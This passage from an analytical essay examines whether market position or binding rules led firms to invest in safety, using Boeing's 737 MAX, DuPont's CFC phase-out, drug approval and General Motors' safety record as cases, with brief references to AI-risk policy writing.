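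| 2017 | Repair of an alert for disagreeing sensors | Boeing, which found the fault itself | Postponed the repair to 2020 and did not tell airlines | An internal review found no effect on safety |
| 2018 | A pause in production | Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory | Continued to increase production | By Pierson's account, a manager replied that the military, unlike Boeing, does not have to make a profit |

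Boeing cited cost several times, but the report rarely gives the price of a precaution. It lists the savings on testing in hours, and the savings on simulator training appear mainly in the Southwest contract. We therefore cannot say whether synthetic airspeed, for example, was cheap or expensive. Boeing had already installed it on the 787, its newest airliner, so the engineering was at least familiar. Management also objected that it might undermine the training promise, an objection that would have applied even if the equipment had been free.

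The crew alerting system was probably more expensive. It displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first when several alerts appear at once. Newly designed airliners had commonly carried such a system since 1982, and the 737 was the only Boeing airliner still in production without one. The FAA allowed a manufacturer updating an old design to skip a newer requirement if compliance was impractical.

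In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing set out a plan to argue that the system's cost was out of proportion to its safety benefit. It asked its finance staff for help on "how to structure our cost story", which suggests that Boeing had reached this conclusion before doing the calculations. Some experts think the system might have reduced confusion in the cockpits of the two aircraft that crashed.

Boeing also had direct evidence that pilots might not react to an MCAS fault in time. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of problem within four seconds. At least six internal documents repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The House Committee found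 no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share those documents.

Disclosing the test result would itself have cost Boeing nothing, but it could have led to simulator training or a redesign, both of which Boeing wanted to avoid. The slow response was a good reason to test more pilots, though a single response does not show how most of them would have performed.

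Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to mark the time left until the aircraft's first power-up in the factory and its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, called the clock an "excitement generator" but agreed that it also reminded staff of the schedule. Many careful organisations count down to deadlines, and the clock doesn't show that anyone skipped a test because of it. Boeing also gave Teal company stock for keeping to the schedule, which is somewhat more telling because it gave him a personal reason to avoid delay.

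It is much harder to blame the race with Airbus for Boeing's handling of a faulty alert, which should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, five months after the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of the aircraft lacked. It decided to wait for a software update due in 2020. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and a manual it supplied to Lion Air a year after discovering the fault still described the alert as working. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

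After the first crash, an FAA review board also concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. But Boeing could have sent the notice at almost no cost and without delaying any deliveries. Sending it would have risked some embarrassment and perhaps a few awkward questions from customers. When a member of Congress asked Boeing's chief engineer for airliners about it in 2019, he said he wasn't sure why the company had not told customers.

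### The cost of the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. It was still grounded when the House report appeared 18 months later. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Airlines also lost money. Southwest lost an estimated $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day in total.

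The $19 billion loss was almost three times what Boeing was expected to save by re-engining the 737, and more than 47 times the largest penalty it could have owed Southwest. If simulator training had cost Boeing $400 million in discounts to Southwest and nothing else, it would have been worth the money as long as it lowered the chance of a $19 billion loss by just over two percentage points. The real threshold was higher, because Boeing might also have lost orders. A manager who believed that any competent pilot would deal with an MCAS fault in four seconds would have put the risk far below that threshold, but anyone who knew about the 10-second test had reason to be less sure.

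After the first crash, Boeing still held strongly to its goal of avoiding simulator training. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In January 2019, Boeing proposed only Level A training on MCAS, which would have required pilots to read about it. Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training a year later, when the whole fleet was grounded and the main commercial reason for avoiding it had gone.

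Boeing also faced a criminal case, which the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts. In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two Boeing employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a case while the defendant meets certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct.

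The Department of Justice had not consulted the victims' families, and a district court later ruled that this violated their rights. Despite its earlier admission, Boeing pleaded not guilty at an arraignment in January 2023, according to the Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

In May 2024, the Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A year later, the two sides replaced the agreement with one in which the Department promised not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, divided among fines, compensation for the families and its own safety and quality measures. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would not have an independent monitor. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025.

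Some of the families asked the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit to overturn the dismissal. On 31 March 2026, the court ruled that the Department had treated them lawfully when it negotiated the 2025 agreement and that it had no power to review whether dropping the case served the public. In May, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The $1.1 billion is about 6% of Boeing's estimate of what the crashes had cost it by early 2020, and some of the money stays inside the company as spending on safety.

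### Competition and the other explanations

Competition best explains why Boeing built the MAX. In January 2011, Boeing's airliner chief expected to build an all-new aircraft. Then one of Boeing's most loyal customers turned to Airbus, and by August Boeing was selling a re-engined 737 instead. With a more secure lead, Boeing would probably have kept the 737 as it was for a few more years and then replaced it with a design that had to meet newer rules, and MCAS might never have existed. But we can't infer from this whether the replacement would have been safe, or why Boeing handled the MAX's risks so badly.

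Many former employees blame a change in Boeing's culture after it merged with McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former staff told the committee that schedules and costs gradually replaced engineering judgement. People who contact an investigation are likely to be among the most unhappy, so their accounts may exaggerate the change. But the accounts fit the decision not to send the notice about the broken alert, which is hard to explain as a response to Airbus.

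Boeing's payments to shareholders are better evidence that it could afford more testing and better alerts. The economist William Lazonick calculated that between 2013 and 2019 the company spent $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends. The total, $60.5 billion, would have paid to develop six new aircraft at Aboulafia's estimate. Boeing was short of time, but it had created some of that pressure itself. With this much money available, it could have connected MCAS to two sensors and still competed with Airbus.

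The merger happened 14 years before the MAX decision, though, and Boeing was planning an all-new aircraft for much of that time, so a focus on profit does not by itself explain the sudden reversal in 2011. Culture and competition probably both contributed. The American Airlines order forced Boeing to respond quickly, and the company's priorities affected which precautions its managers thought they could skip.

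Weak oversight by the FAA also contributed. The agency relied on authorized representatives employed by Boeing, which would bear the cost of any delay they caused. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

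Even a more independent regulator would have had to follow rules for assessing changes to an old design mostly one at a time. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had followed its process for modified aircraft, but that the process did not adequately address how all the changes worked together. A draft FAA review of MCAS found some questionable assumptions but no violation of the agency's regulations.

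The failures of oversight help explain how a dangerous design reached passengers, but not why Boeing wanted to hide the importance of MCAS, which competition helps explain. Still, these failures weaken the claim that competition alone was enough to cause the crashes. If the FAA had known about the 10-second test and insisted on simulator training, Boeing would have lost money to Southwest, and the pilots would have known what they were dealing with.

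Losses on the 787 may also explain some of the cost-cutting on the MAX. Boeing was reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on every 787 it built, and Aboulafia put the accumulated production losses at more than $26 billion by January 2015, on top of development costs. Boeing needed a cheaper aircraft that would make money. However, the $26 billion figure comes from several years after Boeing chose to re-engine the 737, so it cannot show how large the losses looked to managers in 2011.

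The 787 also casts doubt on the idea that Boeing was careful until the A320neo appeared. Boeing had designed most of the 787 before Airbus launched the A320neo. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide in January 2013 after two battery fires. American accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing, weak FAA oversight, and serious deficiencies that both the FAA and Boeing's authorized representatives had missed. These failings were much the same as those on the MAX, even though the 787 was an all-new design and competed with a different Airbus product. Boeing did face other pressures on the 787, including its cost and competition from Airbus for larger aircraft.

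There is little evidence that Boeing spent more on safety when the 737's lead was secure. Albaugh's case for an all-new aircraft in 2011 was commercial, and before the A320neo Boeing had mostly responded to its freedom by waiting. Boeing did put synthetic airspeed and modern crew alerts on the 787, but that was a new design, and modern alerts had long been common on new designs. Boeing's position was also never as secure as a monopolist's, because it had half of the market and could lose a customer like American in a single order. The MAX is therefore evidence of what a threatened leader does, but very little evidence of whether a leader with no close rival would use its slack to improve safety.

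Airbus competed for the same customers, and its re-engined A320 had no comparable pair of crashes, so competition between two manufacturers evidently does not always lead to disaster. Part of the reason is probably the design of the aircraft. The A320 stands higher off the ground than the 737, which left more room for large engines. It is also about 20 years younger, and Airbus designed it from the start around computerised flight controls. Boeing had to fit similar engines to a lower, older aircraft and make the result feel familiar to pilots trained on the previous version.

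Airbus had also chosen when to begin, launching the A320neo seven months before American's order, while Boeing had to respond to a customer's ultimatum. A supporter of the secure-lead view could therefore argue that Airbus's lead gave it time to be careful, which Boeing lacked. An engineer could reply that Airbus had the easier aircraft to modify. Both may be right, and a comparison between two companies cannot show how much each difference mattered.

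## The view that leaders pay when rules bind their rivals too: DuPont and CFCs

Boeing would have had much less reason to fight simulator training if regulators had required it for every new airliner, including Airbus's. On the binding-rules view, a leader accepts such a cost when its rivals must bear it too, and may ask for the rule if it is better placed than they are to sell the safe product. The standard example is DuPont, an American chemical company and once the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for more than a decade, then backed a worldwide treaty to restrict them and promised to stop making them.

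CFCs are stable, have low toxicity and do not burn. For decades, manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. They are so stable that they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules, and ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The harm from one company's CFCs was therefore spread across the whole world over many decades, so DuPont bore almost none of the harm from its own, and no victim could have traced a skin cancer to a particular producer.

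### How a costly rule can raise profits

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that a firm can often do better by raising its competitors' costs than by selling below cost to drive them out. A firm that sells below cost loses money at once and can only hope to earn it back later, while raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may cost the dominant firm almost nothing but shut its rivals out. A taxi company whose cars are all new, for instance, would gain from a ban on taxis more than five years old.

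Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The small firms take the market price as given and supply more when it is higher, and the dominant firm serves the remaining customers. If a rule makes production more expensive for the small firms, they supply less and the price rises. The rule benefits the dominant firm if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost.

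For a small change, the price rises by

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η))

ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and σ is the leader's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by ε percent and the small firms increase their supply by η percent.

Suppose the leader has half of the market, ε is 0.5 and η is 2. A rule that adds $3 to the small firms' costs then raises the price by $2, so the leader gains if the rule adds less than $2 to its own costs. If customers were four times as sensitive to price (ε = 2), the price would rise by only $1. The strategy therefore works best for products that customers cannot easily replace.

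According to Salop and Scheffman, even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase a whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot easily enter and customers have few alternatives. This matters for CFCs because DuPont's largest competitors also stood to gain from the switch to new chemicals. Their later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987), shows that firms other than market leaders can also use such strategies, because a firm does not necessarily need market power in the usual sense to do so.

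Salop and Scheffman write about antitrust law and mostly treat such strategies as harmful because customers pay more. But their measure of welfare counts only gains to customers and firms. A rule that protects people outside the market can be worth having even if one firm supports it for selfish reasons. Restricting CFCs, for example, made coolant more expensive for people who buy refrigerators but protected the ozone layer for everyone.

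In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy". They think such coalitions are often possible because firms in the same industry stand to gain or lose different amounts from a rule. For DuPont, a worldwide treaty meant both a lower λ and a higher S in the inequality.

### A large share of a poor business

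By the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its size gave it lower costs than its rivals, but the business was not very profitable. The original patents had expired in the 1940s, so any chemical company could make CFCs, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts.

CFCs also accounted for only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. CFC sales were about $600 million a year, which implies total revenue of roughly $30 billion. In the early 1980s, the CFC business made an after-tax operating profit of about 3% of sales, which would be $18 million on sales of $600 million. DuPont could easily have afforded to look for a safer product, but it had little reason to expect customers to pay for one.

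### The pledge and the aerosol ban

In 1972, DuPont invited other CFC producers to discuss what happened to the gases after they escaped into the air. Nineteen companies then formed a panel that eventually funded at least $20 million of research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who took part in the phase-out. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not publish their theory that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974.

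In June 1975, DuPont placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* promising to stop making any fluorocarbon that "reputable evidence" showed to endanger health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a highly critical case study of the company, quotes the advertisement. The promise left DuPont to judge when the evidence was good enough. Meanwhile, the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

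Johnson Wax, a large maker of aerosol sprays, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Other consumer brands followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978, the American government banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols. A few other countries did the same, but most of Europe did not, and producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too many factories, so competition kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade.

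The American ban on CFCs in ordinary sprays applied to every seller, so no competitor could win DuPont's customers by ignoring it. But those customers stopped buying CFCs from anyone, and most switched to cheaper propellants such as hydrocarbons. DuPont had a less harmful alternative in mind but no time to bring it to market, so it had nothing to sell in place of the banned product, while its European competitors kept their own business. A market leader therefore does not necessarily support a rule just because it also binds rivals.

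In 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that the gases would deplete ozone by 16%. DuPont helped found a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. By 1983, the Academy had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

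DuPont's chemists had already found several possible substitutes for CFCs. Some were too toxic, but the main obstacle was price. Richard Heckert, who later became the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A refrigerator maker had no reason to pay several times as much for a coolant that worked no better, at least while its competitors could still buy CFCs.

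### From opposition to a worldwide limit

In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had been thinning sharply every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it, but it alarmed the public. By 1986, EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. CFC sales were also growing again, because demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales.

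That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. DuPont's internal assessment recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

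DuPont waited until the Alliance had announced its own change of position, then called for a worldwide limit on emissions in September 1986. In the company's statement, Joseph Glas, the director of its CFC division, wrote that science could not yet specify a safe rate of growth, so a limit would be prudent. He argued that the limit should be international, partly because controls raised "significant trade and economic equity questions". He also complained that neither the market nor regulators had provided the incentives needed to sell substitutes. With those incentives, he thought, producers could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years.

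DuPont had good reason to fear another rule that applied only in the United States. *Stratospheric Ozone Status* (Bledsoe 1987), a White House memorandum from May 1987, accompanied a list of options that included domestic controls, either in place of a treaty or in addition to one. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont would support the treaty only if American officials ensured that the treaty gave European producers no competitive advantage. The Europeans, in turn, feared that DuPont wanted a treaty because it had made a breakthrough in substitutes.

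In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join. This made it harder for a producer to escape the limits by moving elsewhere, which strengthened DuPont's incentive to comply. DuPont would have liked a transition of 20 to 30 years, but it preferred the treaty to a faster phase-out in the United States alone.

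After the treaty was signed, DuPont at first refused to stop making CFCs. On 22 February 1988, three senators asked the company to honour its pledge from the 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Heckert refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not yet call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%. On 24 March, Heckert told the senators that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely. He gave no date for ending production, but the company later set the turn of the century as its goal.

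### What a worldwide rule was worth to DuPont

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the most common CFCs. (A team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated in 1987 that the substitutes would cost 3 to 5 times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram.) At five times the price, a producer could lose 80% of its volume without losing any revenue.

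DuPont hoped to replace as much as 40% of future CFC demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain chlorine but destroy much less ozone. If 40% of the original volume sold at five times the price, revenue would double. Production would cost more, but Maxwell and Briscoe think margins would have been higher too. The substitutes were difficult to make, and each new plant could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont expected fewer competitors than it had in CFCs.

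Customers who needed a coolant could afford these prices if their competitors had to pay them too. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 of CFCs, a substitute costing ten times as much would raise its price to $509, an increase of less than 2%. But as long as CFCs remained legal, a manufacturer could save that $9 by continuing to use them, so only a rule could create a market for the substitutes.

The rule threatened small producers more than DuPont's main rivals. ICI, Atochem and a few others could make the new chemicals, but many small companies, particularly in developing countries, could not. Governments refused to force the large companies to license their technology. The result resembles Salop and Scheffman's case of a protected industry in which costs rise for everyone and the established firms still profit.

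DuPont's spending on substitutes rose and fell with the prospect of regulation:

| Period | Rules on CFCs | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of the 1970s | American aerosol ban, with wider limits possible | $70 million in total, according to Falkner; by another estimate, $3 million to $4 million a year |
| Early 1980s | No wider limits expected | None |
| Mid-1980s | Wider limits under discussion | About $5 million |
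| 1988 | Montreal Protocol signed and ratification under way | Over $30 million |
| 1989 | Governments considering a complete phase-out | Over $45 million |
| By 1993 | Developed countries due to end most production by 1996 | Over $500 million in total, including factories |

The two estimates for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, though they may cover different kinds of work. Spending $3 million to $4 million a year would come to only $15 million to $20 million over five years, compared with Falkner's $70 million. On either estimate, DuPont cut its spending to nothing when the threat of regulation faded and spent much more than before once the treaty was in place. The $500 million it had invested by 1993 equaled about 28 years of CFC profits at the early-1980s rate, so DuPont would have had little reason to spend that much unless it expected a large market for the new products.

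Scientific concern rose and fell at about the same times as the prospect of regulation, so we cannot tell from spending alone which mattered more. But Heckert said DuPont dropped the research because buyers would not pay for substitutes, and regulation could change that more directly than new evidence could.

The investment was also risky. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that one promising substitute for an electronics solvent had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont was relying heavily on HFC-134a, a coolant that contains no chlorine, but testing the coolant's safety would take at least five years. Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, and companies in other countries were also testing alternatives, so DuPont could have helped create a market that a competitor then won.

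Once DuPont had invested in substitutes, it wanted a faster phase-out. In 1991, its executives encouraged the EPA to bring the American deadline forward, and the company moved its own CFC deadline to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It later planned to stop in 1994, but American car makers worried about servicing the air conditioning in 140 million existing cars, and the government asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for another year.

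### Did science alone decide?

DuPont said it had followed the evidence. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that during the week of the decision nobody had discussed the financial effects of the phase-out. Glas wrote in 1988 that DuPont's position had evolved with the best available scientific information (Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*).

The dates in March 1988 support this account. DuPont reversed its position 20 days after Heckert's refusal and nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Earlier estimates of ozone loss had come mainly from computer models, but the panel found that the loss had already happened, including over populated areas. McFarland, the panel's only member from industry, and Steed recommended the phase-out to management as soon as the report was public. DuPont also acted before the regulators, since the head of the EPA first called for going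 beyond the Montreal Protocol that September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

DuPont's account fits the earlier dates less well. By late 1987, aircraft measurements over Antarctica had provided strong evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone there, yet Heckert refused to act in March 1988. A defender of the company could reply that the Antarctic has unusual weather and that ozone losses over Europe and North America were a much better reason to act, but that reply makes the 1975 pledge look narrower than it sounded.

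In 1986, DuPont supported a worldwide limit on CFCs, even though it still described the scientific uncertainties as large and saw no immediate danger from current emissions. Six years earlier, when the National Academy of Sciences was predicting a 16% loss of ozone, DuPont had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. DuPont said it changed its position because CFC production had started to grow again, which its scientists had good reason to worry about. But by then the company also feared stricter American rules, and a treaty could apply the same limits to its European rivals.

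Bedsole may have been right that nobody discussed money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, so managers would not have needed to revisit the finances. But the managers did consider the company's reputation. DuPont's head of external affairs argued that other producers would withdraw if DuPont did not, and wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the credit.

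DuPont also denied that the senators' letter had influenced it. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that company officials visited several senators to explain the new policy but did not visit Robert Stafford, who had started the correspondence. That suggests the letter had at least annoyed them.

The original CFC patents had expired about 40 years before DuPont's 1986 decision, and the company spent much of the decade before it trying to prevent regulation. These dates rule out some critics' further claim that DuPont wanted to replace CFCs because its patents were running out. The lack of patents does help explain why CFC profits were low, but that had been true for a long time.

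Falkner doubts that either profit or science alone explains the phase-out. The Ozone Trends Panel did not recommend a particular policy, and most companies that used CFCs continued to defend the Protocol's limits. He argues that DuPont expected stricter rules and wanted to influence them. He also rejects the idea that producers found a solution that was good for both the environment and their business, since they had fought regulation for more than ten years and lost a profitable market when it came. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on the opportunity the treaty gave DuPont.

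Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the treaty with. In 1986, DuPont was choosing between a worldwide limit and the likelihood of a stricter American one, so the treaty could be its best available option even if DuPont would have preferred no regulation. New evidence probably determined when DuPont acted, and the prospect of a worldwide rule made acting much cheaper.

Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, moved faster. In April 1989, it promised to stop producing CFCs by 1995, and it stopped in 1994. CFCs were only about 0.5% of its sales, and environmental campaigners were giving it bad publicity. This smaller producer was willing to go further than the market leader, probably because it had less to lose. But Hoechst also urged the German government to seek the same cuts across Europe so that its competitors would face them too.

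### Why the substitutes earned less than DuPont hoped

DuPont could not make customers buy its substitutes. CFC-113, which electronics companies used to clean circuit boards, was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1988, the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical company called Petroferm announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients. Other electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. Falkner reports that worldwide use of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. DuPont had encouraged customers to look for alternatives, including ones it did not sell, by telling them that CFCs would disappear.

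European aerosol makers rejected HCFCs and chose hydrocarbons. Most German refrigerator manufacturers did the same after a Greenpeace campaign, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. American safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of the United States, where manufacturers continued to use the chemical industry's products. DuPont therefore benefited from a second set of rules that restricted a competing technology, although they were meant to prevent fires and other accidents.

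Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017, about 85% of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved away from fluorine-based chemicals altogether. This figure includes chemicals other than CFCs and counts uses, not tonnes, so it is only a rough guide to sales. But if producers had kept just 15% of their original volume, they would have needed prices nearly seven times as high to earn the same revenue.

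Congress also taxed the windfall profits that producers could earn as the treaty restricted the supply of CFCs. DuPont had not raised its prices sharply after the treaty, because it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes. The tax still limited what DuPont could gain from the transition.

Regulators then turned to the substitutes, HCFCs. DuPont argued that companies would not invest in HCFCs if they expected another ban, and that without HCFCs, customers would use CFCs for longer. This was partly true, but it also protected DuPont's investment. Critics also had a good case, because HCFCs still destroyed ozone. Multinational Monitor (1990) accused the company of preserving a multibillion-dollar market by changing the chemicals' name. Congress adopted limits on HCFCs in 1990, and in 1992 the treaty's members agreed to phase them out. DuPont and other producers won a long timetable,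 with some uses allowed until 2030.

HFCs, which contain no chlorine, lasted longer as a replacement, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. The Intercept (2018) reports that R-404A, a coolant developed by DuPont, traps 3,922 times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments agreed to cut back HFCs too, and newer chemicals called HFOs are now replacing some of them. This sequence of products alone does not show that companies supported the HFC limits as DuPont had supported CFC limits in 1986, because a company can have a replacement ready without having supported the rule that creates its market.

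### DuPont when no rule bound its rivals

INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case, examines why DuPont did not act when scientists discovered the problem in the 1970s. Some of the reasons were sound. The theory was new, the estimates changed a lot, and DuPont could not have protected the ozone layer by itself. If DuPont, with a quarter of the world's capacity, had stopped making CFCs, other producers with idle factories could have replaced much of its output. DuPont would have lost its CFC business for an uncertain and probably small benefit.

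That argument is much weaker for research. Developing a substitute would have been useful whatever competitors did, and DuPont could afford it. Even on Falkner's higher estimate, its research costs in the 1970s averaged $14 million a year, less than 0.05% of its later annual revenue of about $30 billion. No rival with a safer coolant was threatening to overtake it. Yet DuPont gave up the research in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

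This is hard to reconcile with the secure-lead view. The research did not put DuPont's market position at risk, but the company had no way to earn back what it spent, because its large market share did not make customers willing to pay more for a safer coolant. A supporter of the secure-lead view could say that DuPont's lead was less comfortable than its market share suggests, because its CFC division was short of profit after the aerosol ban, but the parent company had plenty of money.

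DuPont's conduct abroad also followed the rules closely. In 1992, it advertised that it would stop selling CFCs as soon as possible in "the US and other developed countries". The Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries to use CFCs until 2010, and DuPont made no similar promise for those countries in the advertisement.

We cannot be sure what DuPont would have done after 1985 without a treaty. Its scientists were worried, and customers might have abandoned CFCs on their own, as aerosol companies began to do in 1975. But DuPont's record in the early 1980s suggests that it would have kept selling CFCs, and probably put off investing heavily in substitutes, until customers or American regulators forced it to change.

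## The view that accountability decides, not market position: American car makers and Tylenol

On the accountability view, DuPont acted as it did in the early 1980s less because of anything its rivals did than because nobody could trace a skin cancer to its CFCs. If the view is right, a secure market leader will skip even a cheap precaution when the harm falls on others, while a firm in a close race will pay for an expensive one when people can quickly trace an accident to the firm and make it bear the cost.

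In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list race dynamics and corporate indifference as separate factors that make every AI risk worse. They define corporate indifference as companies accepting known risks when profits are at stake. A longer lead might solve the problem of racing, but it would not make a company less indifferent.

### Why drug makers do not skip trials

Askell and colleagues used the drug industry as their example of competition without a race to the bottom on safety. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 50% to 90% of the cost of developing a drug goes to quality and safety measures. That range is wide, and companies would spend some of the money anyway, because they also use trials to learn whether a drug is worth selling.

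Drug companies were not always so careful. In 1937, an American manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, killing more than 100 people. Basic tests would have revealed the poison, but no law required them. Prosecutors could punish the company only for mislabelling the syrup as an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how the scandal led Congress to pass a law in 1938 requiring the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review drugs before they went on sale.

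This history supports the accountability view less clearly than its advocates suggest, because the drug industry fits the binding-rules view equally well. Approval makes a company answer for its product, since a drug that fails its trials earns nothing. But approval also binds every competitor, so no company can get ahead by skipping the trials. Carpenter (2024), who studies approval regulation and its possible use for AI, lists the right mix of approval and liability as a question for future research.

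Approval may also work for drugs because drugs are unusually easy to judge. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* notes that a regulator can judge a drug by an agreed end point, such as five-year survival, though even that causes disputes. Approval can itself make a market leader more secure. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion piece, argues that large companies can survive delays and paperwork that small ones cannot. If that is right, drug makers may test carefully partly because the rules protect them from newcomers.

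Cars are a better test in some ways, because until 1966 American car makers had no federal safety standards to meet and little to fear from the courts.

### General Motors before 1966

In the mid-1960s, General Motors (GM) was about as secure as a large manufacturer can be. It sold roughly half of all new cars in the United States, nearly twice as many as Ford, and made a profit of $1.7 billion in 1964. Road accidents killed 49,000 Americans in 1965.

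In July of that year, GM's chairman and its president, Frederic Donner and James Roche (1965), presented a statement called *General Motors contributions to automotive safety* to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Abraham Ribicoff. When Senator Robert Kennedy pressed them for figures, they put GM's spending on safety research the previous year at about $1.25 million, or 7 cents for every $100 of profit. GM objected that this covered only one kind of research and left out its own engineers' design work on brakes, steering and so on. The objection is reasonable, because it is hard to say how much of the cost of a brake is a safety cost.

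GM's lack of interest in outside research is harder to excuse. Time reported that none of GM's top executives at the hearing had seen a Cornell University survey that compared its door hinges unfavorably with other makers'. Doors mattered because people thrown out of a car in a crash were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury. GM had also refused to help pay for Cornell's crash research ten years earlier. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the Department of Transportation, Ford and Chrysler gave the project $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half its budget. GM could have matched their contribution with a few hours' profit.

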